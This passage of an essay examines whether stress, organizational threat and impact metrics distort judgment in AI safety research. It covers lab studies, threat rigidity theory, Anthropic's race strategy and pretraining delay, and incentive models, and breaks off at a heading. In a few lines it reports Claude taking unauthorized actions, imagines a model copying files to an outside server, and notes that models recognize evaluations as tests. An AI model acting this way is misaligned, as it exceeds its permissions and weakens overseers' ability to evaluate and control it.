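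Defenders of the original interpretation reply that academia is a poor benchmark. It is known for bad pay and for training more researchers than it can employ, whereas AI safety is fairly well funded, so similar levels of distress would suggest that something about the subject itself is hard to bear. This argument is more convincing for permanent staff at wealthy organizations than for people on three-month fellowships, whose prospects are much like a postdoc's. The disagreement matters to funders because longer grants should relieve strain caused by repeated selection, but changing how they review people would do little about fear of catastrophe.

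### Acute stress, chronic strain, hurry and high stakes

Acute stress is a person's immediate response to a challenging or unpleasant situation (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024, *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*). An evaluator may feel it when a model does something alarming during a live test. Chronic strain builds up over months, and most of Greenberg's respondents seem to have it. Time pressure means having too little time to examine the evidence, which can happen to someone who is calm. High stakes mean that a lot depends on the result, which may frighten people or just make them try harder.

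Experimenters can create three of these conditions in an afternoon, but they cannot assign people to a year of chronic strain, so most controlled research concerns acute stress. One standard method, the Trier Social Stress Test, puts participants through a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of a jury trained to show no reaction. Another has them hold a hand in ice-cold water. The mock interview somewhat resembles facing a grant panel, but it is much less like worrying for six months about whether the grant will come through.

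### From deliberate choice to habit

In the usual explanation of how stress harms decisions, the nervous system responds to a stressful event by quickly releasing adrenaline and noradrenaline, and a slower response raises the hormone cortisol. Both responses affect brain regions that people use for planning and self-control. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis, found that stress impaired working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) and cognitive flexibility (the ability to switch between ways of thinking). When either is impaired, people find it harder to work out where each option would lead. Habits don't require this, because a familiar cue is enough to trigger a familiar action.

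A stressed AI safety researcher might keep running the evaluation she knows best even after learning that the newest models can recognize it as a test. The evaluation used to produce useful results, but now she runs it out of habit when a new model arrives.

A good deal of biological research supports this explanation. *Heightened SAM- and HPA-axis activity during acute stress impairs decision-making* (van Herk, Schilder and colleagues, 2024) reviews 44 articles on how stress chemicals interfere with the processes people need for making decisions. Its purpose was to find drugs that might prevent this interference, so it is a better guide to how stress could impair a decision than to how often it does.

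The behavioral evidence for a shift toward habit is weaker. It began with two experiments that Schwabe and Wolf published in 2009 and 2010. Their participants learned to click on one symbol for chocolate milk and another for orange juice, and then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. People who act on their goals should then click less often for the drink they no longer want, but participants under stress kept clicking for it.

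Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, ran preregistered replications of both experiments, with 80 and 95 people. Stress made no difference in either. But the unstressed participants also didn't distinguish between the drink they still wanted and the one they didn't, so there was no goal-directed behavior for stress to disrupt. The failed replications therefore don't show that the original finding was wrong.

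A clearer answer comes from *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put about half of 129 people under stress, then trained everyone for 784 rounds to press particular keys in response to pictures. In the final phase, the trained key was sometimes the wrong one. Stressed participants were no more likely than the others to press it by mistake, and the habit didn't slow them down more than it slowed the others. The study had an 89 percent chance of detecting even a small effect on errors.

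Some earlier studies had found a shift toward habit only in people with poor working memory, or only when chronic stress accompanied acute stress. The second pattern would be worrying in AI safety, where so many people report long-term strain. Zwosta and colleagues tested for it using self-reported chronic stress and did not find it. But their participants were healthy people aged 18 to 30, and a habit learned by pressing keys for less than an hour may differ from a scientist's attachment to a method she has used for years.

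### Risk and patience

Evidence on whether stress makes people take more risks is mixed. The best-known evidence that it does is a 2016 meta-analysis by Starcke and Brand, which covered 32 laboratory studies and found more risk-taking under stress. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* describes some studies in which stress made men take more risks and women fewer, others in which it made men more cautious and did not affect women, and others that found no difference between the sexes. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, a brain-imaging study, people chose the risky option less often just after stress. The safe option in that study also took less thought, so they may have chosen it to save effort.

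*Stress and risk* (Parslow and Rose, 2022) reports a preregistered experiment with 194 people on whether stress changes appetite for risk. The researchers stressed some participants with a group version of the Trier test. Everyone then made a series of choices between two coin-toss bets, one of which became more attractive with each choice. Appetite for risk did not differ significantly between stressed and unstressed participants, and a further statistical analysis substantially supported the conclusion that there was no difference. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

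Their design also suggests a reason for the earlier confusion. If someone who has already switched to the riskier bet then picks the safer one by mistake, an experimenter who just counts safe choices will think they are more cautious than they are. So if stress makes people careless, it can seem to change their attitude to risk. Parslow and Rose list 16 comparable studies, only two of which acknowledged this problem. Five of the 16 found no significant effect, five found more risk-taking in at least some participants, three found less, and three found effects in both directions, depending on the circumstances.

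Even a consistent effect of stress on risk-taking would be hard to interpret because, as Shields and colleagues (2016) point out, taking more risks under stress doesn't necessarily mean deciding worse. For example, a grantmaker who funds only low-risk projects might make better decisions by taking a little more risk.

Impatience would be more clearly harmful, because some of the most useful safety research may take years to produce anything a funder can count. Psychologists measure impatience by offering people a small sum now or a larger one later. In the standard model, the value today of an amount A that arrives after a delay D is

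A / (1 + kD)

where k measures how impatient the person is. Take someone with a k of 0.2 per month who can have €20 now or €40 in three months. The later sum is worth 40 / 1.6 = €25 to them, so they wait. If stress doubled k to 0.4, it would be worth only about €18, and they would take the €20.

Forbes and colleagues combined 11 experiments with 1,097 participants and found no significant effect of stress on patience. The average shift was 0.18 standard deviations toward impatience, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.57 toward impatience to 0.20 toward patience, which is too wide to exclude a fairly large effect. Much of that width came from one study with an extreme result. Without it, the average shrank to 0.03 and the interval ran from 0.17 toward impatience to 0.11 toward patience, which excludes all but a small effect in either direction.

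An earlier meta-analysis by Fields and colleagues (2014) found a moderate to large link between stress and impatience. Most of its 16 studies compared people who reported different amounts of stress, rather than inducing stress. Forbes and colleagues accept that chronic stress may be linked to impatience, but caution that income and education affect both. For example, people who are short of money have good reason both to feel stressed and to take the €20.

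### What very high stakes do

The belief that high stakes hurt performance comes largely from an experiment in rural India. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) describes how 87 residents of a town played six games that required memory, creativity or physical skill. The top prize for each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group. The largest prize was about four-fifths of what the average person in rural India spent in a month (about 495 rupees). Players reached the top level of performance in 25.6 percent of games when the stakes were low, 22.2 percent when they were moderate and 6.3 percent when they were very high.

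Ariely and colleagues suggest several reasons why people choke. Motivated people may start to think about movements they make better automatically, or the prize may distract them. Strong motivation also tends to narrow attention, which hurts performance on creative tasks because they depend on unusual connections. Narrowed attention would be the explanation most relevant to research work. But the 87 players did worse in much the same way across all the types of game, so their results don't help distinguish between the explanations.

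Games with balls and puzzles aren't much like weighing evidence. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, came closer to judgment quality by giving 1,236 students in Nairobi well-known reasoning problems with correct answers. In one of them, 1 percent of the women at a screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80 percent of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer is

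(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

Most people guess far too high because they forget how rare the disease is. If few models are deceptive, an evaluator who gets a positive result from a test for deception also has to account for that rarity.

Some of the students could earn a bonus worth more than a month's income, and others a hundredth of that. The larger bonus made students spend about 40 percent longer on the problems. In five of the six tasks they made about as many errors as before, and in the sixth, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, they made slightly fewer. Between 40 and 90 percent of answers were still wrong, depending on the task. The 68 researchers whom Enke and colleagues asked for predictions had expected much more improvement.

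The Nairobi results are more informative for AI safety than the Indian ones, because safety research depends more on interpreting evidence than on physical skills such as throwing a ball at a target. They suggest that high stakes make people work harder on a problem without making them better or worse at solving it. However, money is an imperfect substitute for the stakes that safety researchers have in mind, and the Nairobi participants had no favorite answer to defend.

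### Challenge and threat

The effect of pressure may depend on whether people think they can cope. Psychologists say people are in a challenge state when they feel they have enough resources, such as skill, knowledge and support, to meet the demands of a task, and in a threat state when the demands seem greater than their resources. The heart pumps more blood and the blood vessels relax in a challenge state, whereas in a threat state the vessels tighten and cortisol prolongs the stress response. A fellow with an attentive mentor might therefore experience a renewal review as a challenge, while another fellow with the same deadline and no help experiences it as a threat.

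*The Effects of Challenge and Threat States on Performance Outcomes* (Hase, Nietschke and colleagues, 2025) combined 62 studies with 7,418 participants. People in a challenge state performed better in several areas, including sport and education, but the effects were small. Hase and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in observational studies, because someone who is good at a task has good reason to feel capable of it.

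Results vary a great deal between studies. In one experiment, every elite junior cricketer the researchers put in a challenge state completed a batting task, while only one in the threat group did. Another team failed to replicate a well-known link between these states and batting performance over a whole season. In a preregistered study, researchers trained video game players for two weeks to see stress differently and found no relationship between the players' state and how well they played. A research project is more like a season than a single innings, so the failed replication is a reason not to expect a feeling measured on one day to predict much.

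### False emergencies and real ones

Few people in AI safety make decisions under laboratory stressors such as holding a hand in ice water, but many believe that time is short. Ordinary deadlines may affect people less than either their supporters or their critics suppose. A 2002 study by Ariely and Wertenbroch suggested that evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else reduce procrastination and improve work. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated the study and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. This weakens the argument that frequent reviews keep people on track, but it provides little evidence about what happens when people have too little time to check the facts.

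Anna Salamon (2022), who has been trying to draw people into AI safety since about 2008, explained in a comment on her essay *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* why she worries about how a sense of emergency spreads. A message that declares an emergency gets passed on more than a calm one, because part of the message is that readers should give up their free time and bother their friends with it. People also decide worse when rushed, as con artists know. A bad argument can therefore spread widely if it makes each person who hears it too anxious to examine it. Someone who hears of an emergency from ten worried colleagues may have much less evidence than it seems, because perhaps none of the ten looked into it.

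Salamon had cut the passage from her essay because she trusted it less than the rest, and she presented the point about rushed decisions as something she had been told. She also accepted that how a claim spreads can't show that it is false, and that finding out requires looking at the evidence on AI itself. She advised being slower to believe a group that says there is an emergency, especially when the group asks people to exhaust themselves for it. People who must act fast can still check later whether the urgency was justified.

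Rob Bensinger, who replied to the essay, puts a high probability on AI killing him and the people he loves. He objected to writing that makes calm sound healthy without arguing that the danger is small. He agreed that people in effective altruism overextend themselves more often than they do too little. But he thought many people need something closer to the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could do good work without first sorting out their lives.

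Both of them can be right, because a real emergency doesn't make every decision urgent. Suppose a team is about to spend six months, or roughly 125 working days, on a project, and could first spend five days looking for a reason to drop it. If finding one would save the whole six months, the check is worth doing whenever the chance of finding one is above 4 percent. Short timelines don't change this much, because they make both the five days and the six months more valuable. But an evaluator who sees a model copying files to an outside server should act first and review the decision afterward, since an hour's delay could do lasting damage.

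### Decisions that take weeks

Choosing a research project, interpreting results or deciding to abandon a line of work usually takes days or weeks. In the experiments on acute stress, people made their choices alone, within a couple of hours of a brief unpleasant event. A researcher who can't think clearly on Monday can look at the data again on Thursday and ask a colleague what she missed. Since the results are mixed even in the laboratory, there is little reason to believe that bouts of stress much affect decisions made over days or weeks. The risk is greater when people have to decide in one sitting, as in a grant interview or the first hour of an incident.

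The experiments give little sign that stress pushes everyone's decisions in the same direction. It seems to make some people bolder and others more cautious, and these errors partly cancel out across a field. If the effects did all go one way, even small ones could add up. For example, a slight preference for familiar methods, shared by a thousand researchers, would change what the field works on.

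Chronic strain remains an open question, because it doesn't lift within a few days. It may also be hard for people to notice in themselves. Salamon recalls giving up an important personal goal for AI safety work around 2016. Friends she consulted then and again a few years later mostly agreed that she was fine, but she later concluded that she had drifted into a kind of depression that made it easier to go through the motions of trying. This is one person's story, but it is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how well they are coping. Strain can also damage a team without affecting anyone's reasoning, if some of the 45 percent who have thought about cutting back or leaving do so and take their experience with them.

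A study could follow the same researchers for several months, asking them each week to rate their strain and forecast the results of upcoming experiments, and then compare each person's accuracy in bad weeks and good ones. This would avoid the problem that strained and relaxed people differ in other ways. Until such evidence exists, stress is weak support for the claim that pressure to show impact impairs judgment. The evidence is stronger that accountability itself can impair judgment, for example when researchers know which answer a funder prefers or have a published position to defend, and this can happen even when they are calm and well rested.

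## How organizations change when they feel threatened

Acute stress seems to have little effect on decisions that one researcher makes over several weeks. A threat can still change how an organization decides by changing who gets to speak, which reports people read and who has the final say. A nonprofit that may lose its only funder could stop listening to its doubters even if nobody there feels especially anxious.

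In the best-known account of how organizations respond to threat, *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that people, groups and organizations under threat take in less information, centralize control and fall back on familiar responses. They named this tendency threat rigidity. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the theory to a company that was cutting staff, explain that a threat in this sense is an external event or circumstance that leads people to expect harm to their vital interests. Losing a main grant would meet this definition, unlike a sharp comment from a reviewer.

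### Less information and fewer deciders

The theory describes the same two changes at three levels. A person under threat pays attention to fewer things and relies more on what they already know. Members of a group seek agreement, so they play down options that differ from the favorite, and the dominant members gain influence. In an organization, messages overload the usual communication channels and decisions move up to senior managers, who add formal procedures and cut costs.

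Suppose a rival releases a model that beats an AI company's best one, and the company's chief executive takes over the decision about when to launch its next model. The safety team used to argue its case in a weekly meeting, but now its concerns reach the executive as two lines in a summary. The company runs the same checks it ran on the last model because nobody has time to design better ones.

Staw and colleagues drew on earlier work, including laboratory studies of stress in individuals, research on conformity in groups and case studies of organizations in crisis, and collected no new data. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a commentary on the paper for people who run teams, points out that most of the evidence on individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s. The earlier researchers also used "threat" and "control" in different senses, and Staw and colleagues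 admitted that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked.

Later writers have often dropped two of the paper's qualifications. One is that a threat should make a group more united, more loyal to its leaders and less tolerant of dissent only if the group blames an outsider and expects to win. If its members blame their own failings or expect to lose, the theory predicts that unity will weaken, dissent will appear and leaders will lose influence. An AI safety team might therefore become more united if it loses funding because a donor changed causes, but start to argue if it loses funding after a failed project.

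Rigidity can also help. When conditions change slowly, the response that worked last time will probably work again. An evaluator whose access keys leak, for example, should follow the existing drill. Rigidity is dangerous when the situation is so new that old lessons no longer apply. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) complain that "threat rigidity" has become a term of abuse, which the people who coined it never intended. Much of AI safety deals with systems that differ from last year's, so familiar responses are riskier there than in most fields, but a team still needs to know which of its problems are new.

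Irving Janis's theory of groupthink holds that close-knit groups talk themselves into bad decisions. Psych Safety notes that every case on which Janis built the theory involved an external threat, so the threat may contribute more to the bad decisions than the closeness does. If so, friendships between people in AI safety affect their judgment less than feeling threatened does.

### When losses make organizations bolder

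Two older theories predict nearly the reverse. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people take more risks when they face a loss. Each further dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. Suppose losing $200,000 feels only 1.8 times as bad as losing $100,000, and a nonprofit's director must choose between a certain loss of $100,000 and a coin toss between losing $200,000 and losing nothing. If the certain loss counts as 1 unit of pain, the coin toss counts as

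0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.9

so the director gambles, although the average loss is the same. The behavioral theory of the firm leads to a similar prediction by another route: managers who miss a target start searching for new ways of doing things, and some of what they find is risky.

George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, try to reconcile these theories by distinguishing the loss of resources from the loss of control. Prospect theory was based on choices about money and lives with known odds, while the cases behind threat rigidity mostly involved chaotic situations in which leaders could not tell what their actions would achieve. George and colleagues therefore expect organizations to break with convention when they may lose resources and to conform when they may lose control. They expect the opposite when organizations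 may gain resources or control.

| What decision-makers expect | Predicted response | How it might look in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of resources | Unconventional | A nonprofit short of money bets on an untried research program |
| Gain of resources | Conventional | An applicant for a large grant copies groups that already have one |
| Loss of control | Conventional | An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill runs only the tests everyone accepts |
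| Gain of control | Unconventional | An institute with new legal powers invents its own tests |

There is some evidence that organizations respond differently to losing resources and losing control. One university that faced a funding cut adopted new budgeting practices, while leaders of activist organizations adopted conventional structures to keep control. In earlier surveys of managers, ratings of the two kinds of threat correlated at 0.50 to 0.56, so they shared only about a quarter to a third of their variation. Managers whom March and Shapira interviewed in 1987 thought that missing a target justified more risk, but also that risk made more sense when they felt in control. However, George and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate their argument and did not test their predictions on new cases. They also note that very large and uncertain losses should make organizations rigid.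 For example, a nonprofit that misses its fundraising target may try something bold, then retreat to safe projects when it has two months of money left.

A threatened organization can also be bold in its spending and rigid in how it works. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* summarizes work by Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and co-authors, who replicated and extended a 2005 study by Gilbert of how companies respond to upheavals such as digital photography. A sense of threat made companies spend more freely but also made their routines more rigid. An AI company might similarly double its safety staff after an alarming incident and then have them all run the old tests, a problem that staff counts and budgets would not reveal.

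### What researchers have tested since

Threat rigidity theory is more than four decades old, but the evidence for it is thinner than its popularity suggests. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the research and found that many scholars who invoke the theory pay little attention to its assumptions or central arguments. Researchers have also applied it to widely varying situations. Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Managerial autism*, relate it to Australian firms whose trouble was rapid growth, and *Coping with the Threat?* (2026) uses it to study how poor performance feedback makes supervisors care only about the bottom line. DeBode and colleagues ask which kinds of threat produce rigidity, under what conditions, and how the effect develops over time and between levels. Anyone applying the theory to AI safety would need to answer the same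 questions.

The most relevant recent test, *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism* (Asija and Ringov, 2025), examines research at publicly listed US manufacturers between 1991 and 2015. It uses court rulings on the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets an employer stop a departing employee from joining a rival if the new job would inevitably lead the employee to reveal trade secrets. Courts in 14 states rejected the doctrine at different times, which made it easier for knowledge to leave firms in those states. Because the firms did not choose the timing, the rulings worked somewhat like an experiment.

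After a rejection, firms' R&D dynamism fell, meaning roughly that their research effort shifted less over time. The drop was larger in firms facing strong competition and smaller in firms with spare money or a good ability to absorb outside knowledge. If the same holds in AI safety, a nonprofit with a year's reserves should find it easier to change direction than one that depends on its next grant.

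But rigidity is only one possible explanation. A firm that can't keep what it learns has less reason to invest in learning, even if its managers are thinking calmly. *Does Knowledge Protection Benefit Shareholders?* (2018) examines the same doctrine and fits this simpler account. Share prices rose when courts in a firm's home state adopted the doctrine and fell when they rejected it, and protection encouraged investment in knowledge. Individual inventors seem to respond differently. According to *Trade Secrets* (2018), stronger protection for employers reduced innovation, probably because inventors who could not easily move had less reason to impress other employers. A weaker doctrine could therefore make firms more cautious and their staff more inventive. A fall in R&D dynamism also doesn't show whether managers took in less information or moved decisions up the hierarchy, the changes Staw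 and colleagues described.

Newer experiments on individuals point away from rigidity. In a thesis on decision-making under threat, Laycock found that threatened participants scored lower on a task in which they had to learn which choices paid off. Yet they were less likely to stick with one choice, and they responded more to short-term rewards. In another task threat raised their learning rate, which is the weight a person gives to the latest result:

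new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest result − old estimate)

If someone expects an option to pay off half the time and then sees it pay off once, their estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.55 with a learning rate of 0.1, but to 0.75 with a rate of 0.5. Threat also made participants more likely to act on their current beliefs. A research team that behaved this way would drop a sound project after one bad result. This would impair its judgment, and a manager who had read about threat rigidity and urged the team to be more flexible would make the problem worse.

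### The belief that a careful company must stay ahead

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a hard test of these ideas. Its leaders think AI could be catastrophic but build it anyway, partly because they believe a careful company at the front of the field makes everyone safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to avoid losing recruits and customers. When new employees have chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice.

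Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. His published position is therefore weaker than the belief that Anthropic must stay ahead, though some people who have worked there describe a stronger version of it.

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026 and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh argues that staff who believe Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify giving up safety principles that would slow it down. At first the company was unsure whether to do research that makes models more powerful at all. Later it aimed to stay near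 the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually, in Zarkesh's account, came to see faster progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

One argument about judgment is that Anthropic justifies pushing ahead largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead, so the better its staff think of its rivals, the harder their own work is to defend. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to think they may be doing harm. Zarkesh felt this personally and "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". Motivated reasoning means letting what people want to be true affect how they weigh the evidence, and it can happen without a funder or manager demanding it.

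Jacob Coxon, another former employee, had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that racing would lead to cut corners in future. He too described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. The two former employees agree that staff distrust rivals a great deal, but disagree about whether this has already weakened safety.

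Zarkesh's letter is better evidence of Zarkesh's own reasoning than of anyone else's. Zarkesh made a serious effort to find other views, talking with hundreds of people outside the company over the three months before the letter. But the wish to feel good about one's choices could bias people who quit, just as it could bias those who stay. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, the conversations left Zarkesh more certain that leaving had been right.

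### A delay of six weeks

On November 30, 2026, four days after the date on Zarkesh's letter, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. It would last at least six weeks, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic was prepared to extend it.

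Anthropic gave up six weeks voluntarily, which counts against the simplest version of the "must stay ahead" belief, that nobody at the company could accept falling behind. Its earlier sacrifices came under more obvious pressure. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work after the incidents, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Zarkesh updated the letter on December 1 and gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for the delay.

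How much the delay proves depends on how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay is nearly half of it. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and much of the progress that would have gone into the model still happens.

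Anthropic said it wanted time to make one model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks may be enough to fix a known weakness even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate is more useful for judging the company's priorities. If the delay sets Anthropic's own progress back by days rather than weeks, it is a small sacrifice, and a company determined to stay ahead could still make it.

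A less prominent part of the announcement may set Anthropic back more. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Anthropic has adopted the rule only as an experiment. Whether it keeps the rule when a rival is about to overtake it would be a better test of its priorities than the six weeks.

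### Rigidity, motivated reasoning or strategy

The episode fits threat rigidity only in part. The theory predicts distrust of outsiders and pressure to agree in a group that blames an external rival and expects to win, and IT之家 reports that Zarkesh used to describe Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind". But Anthropic has repeatedly changed its strategy, and a voluntary delay is hardly a familiar response to competition. Zarkesh's history of growing acceptance of risk seems to fit prospect theory better. Neither the letter nor Amodei's essay contains much evidence on whether decisions moved up to senior leaders or information stopped flowing.

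There is also a respectable case that the strategy is sound. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that if fast development has about an 80 percent chance of going well in Anthropic's hands and 60 percent in anyone else's, it would be a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone. One can extend this by supposing that Anthropic wins the race with probability w if it stays in, and that its participation speeds up everyone enough to lower the chance of a good outcome by h. Staying in is then better if

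w × (0.80 − 0.60) > h

If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of winning and a 20-point advantage over its rivals, it should stay as long as the harm from the extra speed is less than about 6.7 percentage points. If the advantage is only 5 points, the limit drops to about 1.7. This calculation leaves out the benefit Amodei stresses most, influence on other companies' safety, which would favor staying. Still, the conclusion depends heavily on how much worse the rivals are, which Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's staff have a motive to exaggerate.

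Critics who accept the strategy's premises can still ask whether the company acts on them. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, argues that anyone who builds such a technology because others would do it worse has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. Amodei's essay is some evidence that he accepts this, since it proposes legislation to slow the whole field and to let the government block training that poses an unacceptable risk. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Settling that would require access to Anthropic's internal schedule.

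Anthropic's response to a recent disclosure by OpenAI is just as hard to interpret. In November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text that is normally kept secret. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch and, IT之家 reports, criticizes Amodei for giving it a single sentence. A company with a motive to distrust its rival might well play down a friendly gesture, but it might also have good reasons to. As Zarkesh concedes, pretraining loss is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, and OpenAI may prefer this measure because it suits OpenAI.

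The episode doesn't clearly show rigidity, motivated reasoning or sound strategy. The most direct evidence is for motivated reasoning, but it is one person's account of their own thinking. Anthropic could learn more by asking its staff to forecast what rivals will do, such as whether OpenAI will keep a particular safety commitment for the next six months, and scoring the forecasts. If staff consistently predicted worse behavior than occurred, and people outside the company who made the same forecasts did not, this would be good evidence that the need to stay ahead had distorted the staff's judgment.

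## How impact measures shape the choice of research

When safety groups decide what to work on next, they usually know which results they will be able to count. A nonprofit that reports its publications to donors may end up doing whatever research yields publications, and this can happen in three ways. Its researchers may put more time into papers because papers keep them employed, while knowing that a paper is not the same as a safer AI system. They may instead lose sight of that difference. Or their work may not change at all, while donors keep funding the groups that publish most and newcomers copy those groups.

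When a donor counts papers, researchers may knowingly shift their effort toward publishing, a response economists analyze with multitask models. They may also come to treat the paper count as if it were the aim itself, which is called surrogation. Selection occurs when high scorers survive and spread. Only surrogation impairs judgment in the strict sense, because people who knowingly pursue papers are still aware that they are doing so. If the donor stopped counting papers, researchers who had knowingly shifted their effort could shift it back within weeks. Surrogation would probably take longer to fade, and the effects of selection would last until the field had hired different people.

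### Paying for the half of a job that one can count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill what the tests covered. The opponents thought a fixed salary would do less harm. The usual economic models of incentives could not represent the worry about neglected work because they gave the worker only one task, so Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model with several.

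In a simple version, a researcher divides her week between t₁ hours of work that nobody can measure, such as looking for flaws in her own results, and t₂ hours of work that produces countable output. Her pay is

w = β + αx, where x = t₂ + noise

Here β is a fixed sum, x is the output her funder counts, α is the reward for each unit of it, and C(t₁, t₂) is the burden of her work in fatigue and lost free time. She adds hours to each task until the burden of one more hour equals its reward, which is α for measured work and zero for unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so she still does some unmeasured work.

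Suppose the value of her research is t₁ × t₂, so that unchecked papers are worthless, and so is checking when there is nothing to check. Suppose also that

C = ½(t₁ − 20)² + ½(t₂ − 20)² + ½(t₁ − 20)(t₂ − 20)

Without a reward for output, she works 20 hours on each task. The last term means that extra hours on papers make each hour of checking more tiring, so the tasks compete for her effort.

| Reward per unit of output (α) | Hours on countable output | Hours on checking | Value of the research | Value minus her cost |
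|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 6 | 28 | 16 | 448 | 424 |
| 12 | 36 | 12 | 432 | 336 |
| 18 | 44 | 8 | 352 | 136 |

A small reward for output helps, because the researcher works longer and checks her work only a little less. At the highest reward, her output more than doubles, but her research is worth 12 percent less than it would be with no reward. A funder who saw only her output would conclude that every increase in the reward had helped.

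Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result is that if an hour of work is equally tiring on either of two tasks, any reward for one, however small, makes people drop the other. When the neglected task is vital, the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the funder can measure the other task well. The result reverses when doing one task makes the other easier. A researcher who finds flaws in her argument while writing it up will do more checking if someone pays her to write. So in this model, whether counting papers is harmful depends on whether publishing displaces careful thought or prompts it. That probably differs between someone with a year to finish a paper and someone with 12 weeks.

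All of this is deduced from a model, though Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that companies act as it predicts. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. But a finding about how businesses design jobs is little evidence of what scientists do when a grant depends on their output.

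### Mistaking the measure for the aim

Surrogation, in which managers act as though a performance measure were the strategic goal it stands for, has more direct experimental support, though the evidence is limited. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012), which introduced the term, reports two experiments in which there was more surrogation when pay depended on a single measure of a goal than when it depended on several. If this result carries over to AI safety, a fellowship that judges people on papers alone would encourage more surrogation than one that also considers, say, whether other teams use the work.

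In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online workers to read a business case and make decisions as managers. Workers who earned more for a better score on a performance measure surrogated more than those on fixed pay, meaning they were more inclined to treat the measure as if it were the strategy itself. The experiment found no difference between workers whose case described a controlling company culture and those whose case described a flexible one, but with about 20 people in each of the four groups, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

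People who have spent years worrying about AI may hold on to their aims better than participants paid a few dollars to play managers. Akinyele also describes later work by Choi and colleagues in which managers were less prone to surrogation if they had helped select the strategy, but only discussing it did not necessarily help. Senior safety researchers often set their own agenda, so they should be less prone to surrogation than a fellow who joins a mentor's project and inherits its benchmark.

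### Labs that never cheat

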